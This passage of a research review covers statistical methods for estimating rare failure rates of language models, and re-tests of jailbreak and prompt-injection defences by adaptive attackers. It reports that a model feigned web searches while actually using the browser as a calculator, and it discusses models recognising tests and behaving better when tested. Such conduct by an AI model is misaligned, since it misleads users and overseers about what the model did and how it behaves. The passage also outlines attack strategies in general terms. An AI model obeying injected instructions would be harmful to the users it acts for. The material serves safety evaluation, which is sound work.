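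Suppose a driving agent crashes on 10% of tracks with a hairpin bend and never on other tracks. One track in 1,000 has a hairpin, so the true crash rate is 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 random tests would produce 0.1 crashes on average. If the tester instead uses hairpin tracks for half of the 1,000 tests, the agent crashes about 50 times. Hairpins are 500 times as common in these tests as in ordinary use, so the tester counts each crash as 1/500 of a crash. The total is then about 0.1 crashes in 1,000 tests, which matches the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

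Now suppose the agent also crashes on 90% of tracks with a tunnel. Tunnels are as rare as hairpins, no track has both, and the tester doesn't know that tunnels are dangerous. The true crash rate is now 10 in 10,000. The tester draws the other half of the tests at random from tracks without hairpins, so only about 1 test in 2,000 has a tunnel. A run of 1,000 tests has a 64% chance of including no tunnel crash. In that case the estimate is still about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000.

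If one tunnel crash occurs, it counts as two, because tunnels are half as common in the test as in ordinary use. The estimate then jumps to about 21 in 10,000, twice the true rate. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the correct value, but most single tests produce estimates that look reliable and are far too low.

Uesato and colleagues sampled each condition with probability proportional to p(x) times the square root of its predicted risk, which gives the least variable estimate if the predictions are right. To guard against wrong predictions, they suggest also running the same number of random tests and using the random result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests. In the tunnel example, 5,000 random tests would produce about five crashes, whereas an estimate of 1 in 10,000 implies only 0.5.

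### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used language models with one, two or four layers, which were small enough to run billions of times. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or scrambled Python code, and recorded which token the model rated most likely to come next. From the results, they selected up to 256 target tokens whose probability of being rated most likely was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

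Each estimation method could then use about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of the targets even once. Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled an input token more often if the gradient suggested that it raised the target's score, and treated each position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that gave the target a high score, so it could find tokens that worked only in combination.

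The other two methods didn't need to find an input that produced the target. One split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined the first part from each input with the second part from every input. This turned 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other, the simplest method, fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

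The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates were off, calculated from the mean squared error of their logarithms. The last row is for always guessing the same probability, which does about as well as random sampling could.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
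| Recombined internal activity | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate method at every size, but the better version was still typically off by a factor of four to six. Some of that error comes from the reference figures. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability can easily be off by half.

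These results make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, both importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero.

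Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that approaches the target in stages. It samples the model's internal activity, keeps the samples closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten samples passes at each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million. This method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombining internal activity did best because its estimates tended to be too high. Testers who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a danger might therefore prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate.

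Finding a failure can also be much harder than estimating its rate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

### Asking the same question many times

A larger model may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models. For each request, they first took one reply, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 replies. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply, and the minimum share of vulnerable requests that the single reply missed.

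| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies | Minimum miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 97% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 96% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 98% |

These miss rates depend on an accurate judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will flag 63% of requests at least once in 10,000 replies, even if none of them is harmful. The judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can't explain most of the 74.0% flagged for Llama-3.1-8B unless they were much more common for that model.

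*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that the measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Repeating requests unchanged appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, but on 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review.

Predicting the effect of more attempts requires knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success on half the requests and a 0.01% chance on the other half. After 100 attempts at each request, about 50% of the requests would have succeeded at least once, because nearly all of the harder half would still have failed every time. If every request had the average chance of about 5%, the figure would be 99%.

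Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They fit it to the number of successes for each request in n attempts, then predict the share of requests that would succeed within a larger number N:

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) · (n/N)^α

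The fitted number α is smaller when more requests have very low chances of success. For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 40% (0.1^0.4) of the remaining requests would still not have succeeded after 1,000 attempts. The predicted success rate at that point is 84%.

Feng and colleagues report that they used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that an attack's rank can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made small random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

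The prediction becomes less certain for much larger numbers of attempts. The formula always approaches 100%, but if a tenth of the requests can never succeed, the true rate will stop at 90%. After a hundred attempts, a request that can never succeed looks almost the same as one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports experiments with up to about 10,000 attempts in which the success rate did not follow one fixed power law. In a finite set of requests, the last part of the curve depends on the few hardest requests, so a formula fitted to the earlier part may not hold there.

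### Making a language model fail more often

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be wrong for another.

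Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give examples of importance sampling going wrong as it does with the tunnels. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write more secure code. Then they compared its token probabilities before and after training and pushed them back past their original values until the model often wrote insecure code again. In one case, 124 of 1,024 samples from this amplified model failed.

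The researchers used these failures for ordinary importance sampling and for a second method, which estimated how fast the failure rate was changing and extended a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the trained model. A single batch is enough for the second method because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies. They could therefore estimate its percentage change by averaging the percentage changes in the probabilities of the sampled failures, calculated from the token probabilities.

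The table compares the estimates with direct counts from much larger samples for five of the 12 targets for which the model wrote whole functions. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matched the count. Coverage is the share of failures in the direct count whose code also appeared among the amplified model's failures.

| Direct count, per million | Straight line, ratio to count | Importance sampling, ratio to count | 95% interval for importance sampling | Coverage |
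|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.008–0.020 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.19–52 | 0% |
| 80 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.021–0.091 | 12% |
| 3,900 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 0.85–2.11 | 90% |
| 190 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.58–1.91 | 97% |

In the first row, the importance-sampling estimate was 77 times too low, and the top of its interval was 50 times too low. The amplified model failed in different ways from the trained model, and the interval can't account for failures missing from the batch. In the second row, one rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high.

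The straight-line estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of 41 targets, including simpler tasks in which the model completed a single expression. It assumes that the failure rate keeps changing at the same pace back to the trained model. Importance sampling relies on a different assumption, so a large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning. However, both estimates were far too low in the third row. Testers also can't check the coverage, because calculating it requires the large direct sample that the method is meant to avoid.

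### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures on untested queries. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability differs between queries even if every reply so far has been harmless. For much of the study, they asked about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, so they did not have to sample it.

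They convert each query's p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the worst of n deployment queries, Jones and colleagues set the share to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and they assume the Gumbel shape.

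Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the queries become ten times rarer. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. One query in 10,000 would then have a p of at least 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a p of at least 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 1.7%, although every query in the test may have had a much lower p.

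Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast risk in larger simulated deployments. They forecast the risk from the worst query in deployments of up to 90,000 queries, and the aggregate risk, or the chance of at least one bad reply, in deployments of up to 500,000. The table shows the typical factor by which the forecasts were wrong, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale. The comparison method fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries.

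| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

The factor-of-50 error comes partly from a minority of very poor forecasts, since 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were too low 34% of the time with the line and 72% of the time with the bell curve. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and checked them for a key word, forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

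A tail fit can fail badly when the test is missing a separate kind of query. If one query in 50,000 uses an unusual format that draws a harmful reply 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none of them. In that case, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%, even though a deployment of that size has an 86% chance of including at least one query in the unusual format. A good fit doesn't rule out this problem, because the ten highest scores can lie on a perfect line even when the test has missed these queries.

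Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so the errors they measured don't include the effect of users changing their behaviour or attackers adapting to the model. Their largest deployments were also only about 1,000 times the size of the tests. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would go a thousand times further than they could check.

### Forecasts checked against real use

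OpenAI has compared another method's forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in real conversations with the new model.

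The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also covered, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

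Reusing the previous model's rates was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate than this baseline overall, but they were more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

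Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual as a result. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and a similar share of those from simulated conversations.

The comparison can't reveal failures that the grader misses both before and after release, and it excludes business customers and conversations with attached files. The simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 10 million has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. By that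 calculation, a billion conversations would include about 100 such failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. This use of importance sampling would work only if the testers already had some idea of where the failures were.

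## Language-model defences tested again by stronger attackers

Sampling ordinary conversations can't show how often a determined attacker would succeed, because the attacker chooses what to send. Usually the only way to check a search for failures in a defended language model is to run a stronger search. The additional failures it finds are a lower bound on what the first search missed.

Designers of image classifiers met this problem first. Uesato and colleagues, for example, cut PixelDefend's measured accuracy from 75% to below 10%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then re-tested 13 newer defences from leading conferences. Almost all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all 13 substantially, most of them to the level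 of a baseline model. They used no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to theirs.

### Twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections

Attackers of language models mainly attempt jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user.

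Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences against these attacks. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that designers usually test against a fixed list of old attacks, or run a generic automated attack with little computing power. The team instead chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

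The table shows the results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The fixed test used one ready-made attack text. The adaptive search could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario and revise its text based on the results. The percentages are the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the minimum miss rate assumes that both tests covered the same scenarios.

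| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Minimum miss rate of fixed test | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 70% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 72% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 78% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 83% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
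| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 69% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 100% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, no attack in the fixed test succeeded, with or without a defence, so the test couldn't show whether any defence helped. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON both stopped every attack in the fixed test, but the adaptive search broke most of the scenarios. PIGuard held up best, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

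The results for the other five defences were similar. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections. Its designers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues also succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and every case they tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got the model behind it to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as for a model with no defence.

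These tests differed from the original ones in several ways at once, including the number of tries, the feedback and the attacker's knowledge of the defence. One comparison isolates the effect of that knowledge. Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked and in 95% with full details of it. A test that kept the design secret would therefore have missed at least 20% of the scenarios that an informed attacker could break.

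Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether each defence could be broken rather than how hard it was to break. A defence that eventually fails may still be worth having if breaking it takes a lot of effort. They do report the median number of queries before the first successful attack, which for Gemini rose from 13 with no defence to 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard.

These medians leave out the scenarios that the search never broke, which can make a defence look weaker than it is. With Prompt Sandwiching, the median for GPT-5 Mini fell from 58 queries to 38 even though the search broke fewer scenarios, probably because the median no longer included some of the harder ones. With Spotlighting, the reported median is 73.5 queries, but the search broke only 47% of the scenarios, so the median over all of them is more than 800.

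### Human attackers and automated ones

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red teamers with six automated attacks on 240 harmful requests. In the automated results, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Automated attacks | Human red teamers | Minimum miss rate of automated attacks |
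|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 84% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 87% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 22% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 70.4% | 100% |

The automated figure for CYGNET comes from its developers, who may have set the model up differently, so the last row is less reliable than the others. Still, that row suggests that automated attacks can rank defences wrongly, because CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack but the red teamers broke it more often.

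The red teamers' results are also only minimums. A year later, Nasr and colleagues tested RR under the name Circuit Breakers and succeeded on 100% of requests from the same benchmark. If the two versions of RR and the two sets of requests are comparable, the red teamers missed about 48% of the requests that could succeed, and the minimum share missed by the automated attacks rises from 84% to 92%.

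The comparison reflects differences in attack conditions as well as human skill. The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, whereas people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successful attacks on these requests took more than one turn. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same one. However, two of the automated attacks could use the model's internals, which the people couldn't see. Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that human red teaming is superior.

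The extra failures count as misses only if the first test was meant to cover the inputs that caused them. A single-message attack can't find a failure that needs five messages. That failure isn't a miss if the developer claimed only that the model resists single messages, but it is one if the developer plans to release a chatbot, because users can send as many messages as they like.

Six automated attacks together succeeded more often than the best single attack, but the size of the gain depended on the defence. Against DERTA, the best single attack succeeded on 35% of requests and all six together on 68.3%. Against LAT, the figures were 5.8% and 10%.

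Nasr and colleagues also compared their adaptive search with human attackers, using a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search broke 20 (69%), while participants collectively broke all 29. The search therefore missed nine scenarios (31%) that people could break.

That comparison treats a large crowd as one attacker and gives the search a single run per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. Nasr and colleagues found that the search's results varied a lot between runs, so they expect several independent runs to break more scenarios.

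### Success per attempt and success per target

The crowd's 100% is the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, and the share of attempts that succeeded was far lower. Only 1.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of GPT-5 protected by MELON, but at that rate 300 independent submissions would have a 96% chance of including at least one success. The share of scenarios broken measures whether a persistent group will eventually get in, and the success rate per attempt helps estimate how much effort that would take.

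Even the success rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which people competed for prize money by trying to make AI agents misbehave. The company Gray Swan ran it, and the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies sponsored it. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 271,588 chats. They could read each reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and 8,648 succeeded, which is about 13% of submissions and 3% of chats.

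The success rate was therefore 12.8% per submission and 3.2% per chat. The per-chat rate is a minimum, because some of the chats that nobody submitted may also have succeeded. Neither rate measures the share of the models' assigned tasks that anyone subverted.

Gray Swan has repeated its injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Repeated contests could show whether newer models take more effort to break, but a change in the success rate alone wouldn't show this, because the participants and their experience also change.

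The competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows how misleading a success rate per attempt can be. They ran each challenge with and without a defence and didn't tell participants which version they were attacking. In 17 of the 30 comparisons they report, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence in place. For instance, PromptGuard appeared to raise the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.3% to 23.8%.

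The defences are unlikely to have made so many attacks easier. More plausibly, different people attempted the two versions, or made different numbers of submissions. A prize for the shortest successful text also gave people who had already won a challenge a reason to keep submitting. Each of these factors can change the share of submissions that succeed without changing the system's security.

Chouldechova and colleagues found another unequal comparison in a study that gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but sent the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova's team sent each plain request 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more varied, 83% succeeded at least once. Their judge wasn't identical to the study's, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage could have come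 from having more tries.

Repetition may also explain part of the gap between the fixed and adaptive tests on AgentDojo, since the search had up to 800 queries per scenario. That wouldn't change the minimum miss rates, because the fixed test still missed the failures it would have found with more tries. But if repetition explains most of the gap, testers could easily improve the old test by running it many times.

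### Adaptive search compared with fixed prompts

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, made a similar comparison with newer models. In their system, one language model writes a test, a second, the target, responds to it, and a third judges the response. The verdict influences what the first model tries next. For comparison, they sent stored prompts unchanged to the same targets. Every target with a comparison result failed at a higher rate on the adaptive tests than on the stored prompts.

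One experiment kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried seven models in each of two other roles, test writer and judge. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5% on fixed prompts, depending on the judge, and from 8.1% to 77% on adaptive tests, depending on both the writer and the judge. The writer affected the adaptive rate much more than the judge did. The rate averaged 57.8% with GPT-5.5 writing the tests and 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a tester who used only Gemini would have reported less than a quarter of the rate found with GPT-5.5.

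Unlike the AgentDojo results, these percentages can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the adaptive system deliberately runs more of its tests on weaknesses it has already found. Suppose a model fails on one topic in 20, and the system finds this early and uses 700 of its next 1,000 tests on that topic. If the model fails all 700, the failure rate for those 1,000 tests is at least 70%, but the model still has a problem with only one topic. In the tests of tool-using agents, a single type of weakness did account for most of the tests and most of the failures. Zhang and colleagues say their rates describe what the search found, not how common failures are in use.

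The adaptive search also missed failures that the fixed prompts found. In tests of whether a model used tools only within its authority, the fixed prompts found failures in all seven models on one large set of cases, while the adaptive search found none in four of them. It may have run few such tests on those four models because it was targeting other weaknesses. A tester who replaced the fixed prompts with the adaptive search would have missed those failures, so it is safer to run both and combine the results.

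### When the judge counts too many failures

A stronger search can also report failures that aren't real, because automated judges sometimes mistake a refusal for a success.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the judge matters in Garak, a widely used program that tests language models automatically. They kept the attacks and replies the same but replaced Garak's own judges, which mostly look for particular words or patterns, with a language model. The two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in the worst.

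To see which was right, Erez and colleagues used another language model as a referee. Across the 22 categories, Garak's judges agreed with the referee 72% of the time, and the replacement agreed with it 89% of the time. The referee makes mistakes too, though it matched a human's verdicts on 93% of 200 replies. In ten of the 14 disagreements, it recorded a success where the human did not. Garak's simpler judges were more accurate than the replacement in four of the categories, so a language model isn't always the better choice.

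Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They base this figure on how often the replacement judge disagreed with the referee, so the full shift would occur only if all the errors went the same way. If false alarms and overlooked successes cancel out, the overall rate can be right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

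Errors by the judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each system succeed and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. For the first system, the judge flags 76% of the harmful replies and 16% of the harmless ones; for the second, it flags 90% and 30%. Testers who know these error rates can correct for them, but few jailbreak studies report them separately for each system.

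A failure count can be wrong because some test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that the study of 17 jailbreaks had treated as harmful. Only one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy if a model had answered it. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Answering either of those two isn't a failure, and judging the replies more carefully doesn't change that.

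Judge errors are a particular danger for adaptive searches, because using the judge's score as feedback steers the search towards anything that raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw one of their attacks increase its score without achieving anything meaningful, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. AgentDojo also scores attacks by what the agent did, not just by what it wrote. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain a jump from 0% to 89%.

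Li and colleagues took similar care. Their automated judge often accepted incomplete or irrelevant answers, so they counted an automated attack as successful only if a human reviewer confirmed it. Human attacks had to pass human review and then the automated judge, which rejected 6% to 12% of those the reviewers had approved. The gap between human and automated attacks may therefore be slightly larger than the table shows.

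### Which defences researchers choose to re-test

All 13 image defences and all 12 language-model defences did much worse when researchers re-tested them, but this doesn't show that every defence would. Researchers may prefer to re-test defences they expect to break, and a re-test that confirms the original result is probably harder to publish. If researchers re-tested 30 defences and published only the 12 that broke, readers would see 12 failures out of 12.

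Tramèr and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by choosing their 13 defences before attacking them and reporting every result, so they didn't drop any that survived. The 13 still aren't a random sample, because the team chose defences that illustrated different ideas.

Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they attacked, but they left out a class of defences, some of which would have held. These defences make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside material, so that hidden instructions can't change the plan. They didn't run the attack on these defences because it was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They point out that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

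Some re-tests do leave the original figure standing, as Uesato and colleagues' did for an image classifier trained on adversarial examples.

Li and colleagues excluded defences that had been optimised against one particular attack. Automated attacks might have missed an even larger share of failures on those defences, because an attack can miss many of the failures that remain after a model is trained against it, as happened with HotFlip on film reviews.

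## Correcting a failure estimate when the search is known to be incomplete

When no stronger search is available, a tester can measure how often the existing search succeeds on a positive control and use that detection rate to correct the failure count.

Suppose an automated search, with up to 50 attempts per request, appears to make a language model answer 200 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 20%. To find out how much the search misses, the tester trains a copy of the model to answer 50 other requests whenever the user words them in a particular way. The same search succeeds on 30 of these, a detection rate of 60%. The tester then estimates that the model would answer 20%/0.6, or 33%, of the 1,000 requests under some wording.

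Fifty controls give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 74%, so the estimated failure rate ranges from 27% to 44%. This range is much wider when the detection rate is low. If the search had succeeded on only 3 of the 50 controls and 1% of the requests, the estimated failure rate would be 17%, with a range from 6% to 80%.

### Allowing for false alarms

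Dividing by the detection rate assumes that every counted failure is real. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for disease surveys in 1978 that also corrects for false alarms. It uses the test's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity, the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the equation given earlier for the measured rate that an imperfect judge should produce. Solving that equation for the true rate gives

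true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When specificity is 100%, this is the same as dividing by the detection rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers.

To measure specificity, the tester could run the search against a stand-in model that refuses everything. If the judge still flags a reply for 5 of 100 requests, the specificity is 95%, and the corrected estimate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15/0.55, or 27% instead of 33%.

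The uncertainty has three sources: the 1,000 requests, the 50 positive controls and the 100 requests to the stand-in. Edwards and colleagues give the variance as

[r(1 − r)/n + a(1 − a)t²/m + b(1 − b)(1 − t)²/k] / (a + b − 1)²

where r is the observed rate in n cases, a is the sensitivity measured on m controls, b is the specificity measured on k controls, and t is the corrected rate. In the example, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 17% to 37%. The two sets of controls account for four fifths of the variance. Testing another 50 positive controls would therefore narrow the interval more than testing another 1,000 requests.

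Edwards and colleagues' example has the same problem. In a survey of pregnant participants in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that error arises because the specificity estimate comes from only 32 people without HIV.

The formula can also give impossible results. If the search had flagged only 3% of the requests, fewer than the 5% expected from false alarms alone, the estimate would be −3.6%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, sets such results to zero. The interval in this case still extends to about 5%, so a zero would not prove that the system is safe. That upper limit is also rough, because Rogan and Gladen's interval relies on a normal approximation and therefore performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and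 frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. The peer-review study instead got its interval by recalculating the estimate 10,000 times, each time resampling the data and drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity.

A judge's false alarms build up over repeated attempts, so the tester has to measure its specificity with the same number of attempts as in the real test. In one example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. That correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful, so it doesn't account for missed failures.

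People can often simplify the correction by checking every flagged failure, after which they only need to divide by the detection rate. Disease surveillance usually works this way. In a review of ways to show that farm animals are free of a disease, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that when an infection is rare or absent, investigators follow up each positive test until they confirm or refute it. The investigators can then treat the test's specificity as perfect.

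### When a detection rate transfers

The correction can fail badly if the detection rate comes from a different system. Huang and colleagues computed the exact share of vulnerable texts for several networks, so this can be tested. For each task, the table uses HotFlip's detection rate on the ordinarily trained network to correct its result on another network. The percentages exclude plain errors.

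| Task and training of the second network | Detection rate on the ordinary network | HotFlip found | Corrected estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, three typos, random changes | 62% | 42.0% | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Reviews, three typos, against HotFlip | 62% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 53.2% |
| Reviews, three synonyms, against HotFlip | 90% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 10.4% |
| News, two typos, against HotFlip | 58% | 5.0% | 8.7% | 8.9% |

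Three of the corrected estimates are close to the truth, but the second is too low by a factor of eight because HotFlip's true detection rate on that network was 8%, not 62%. A confidence interval around that estimate would have run only from about 5% to 8%, so it wouldn't have revealed the error. The last two rows show that training against the attack doesn't always ruin the correction, but a tester can't tell from HotFlip's results alone whether it has.

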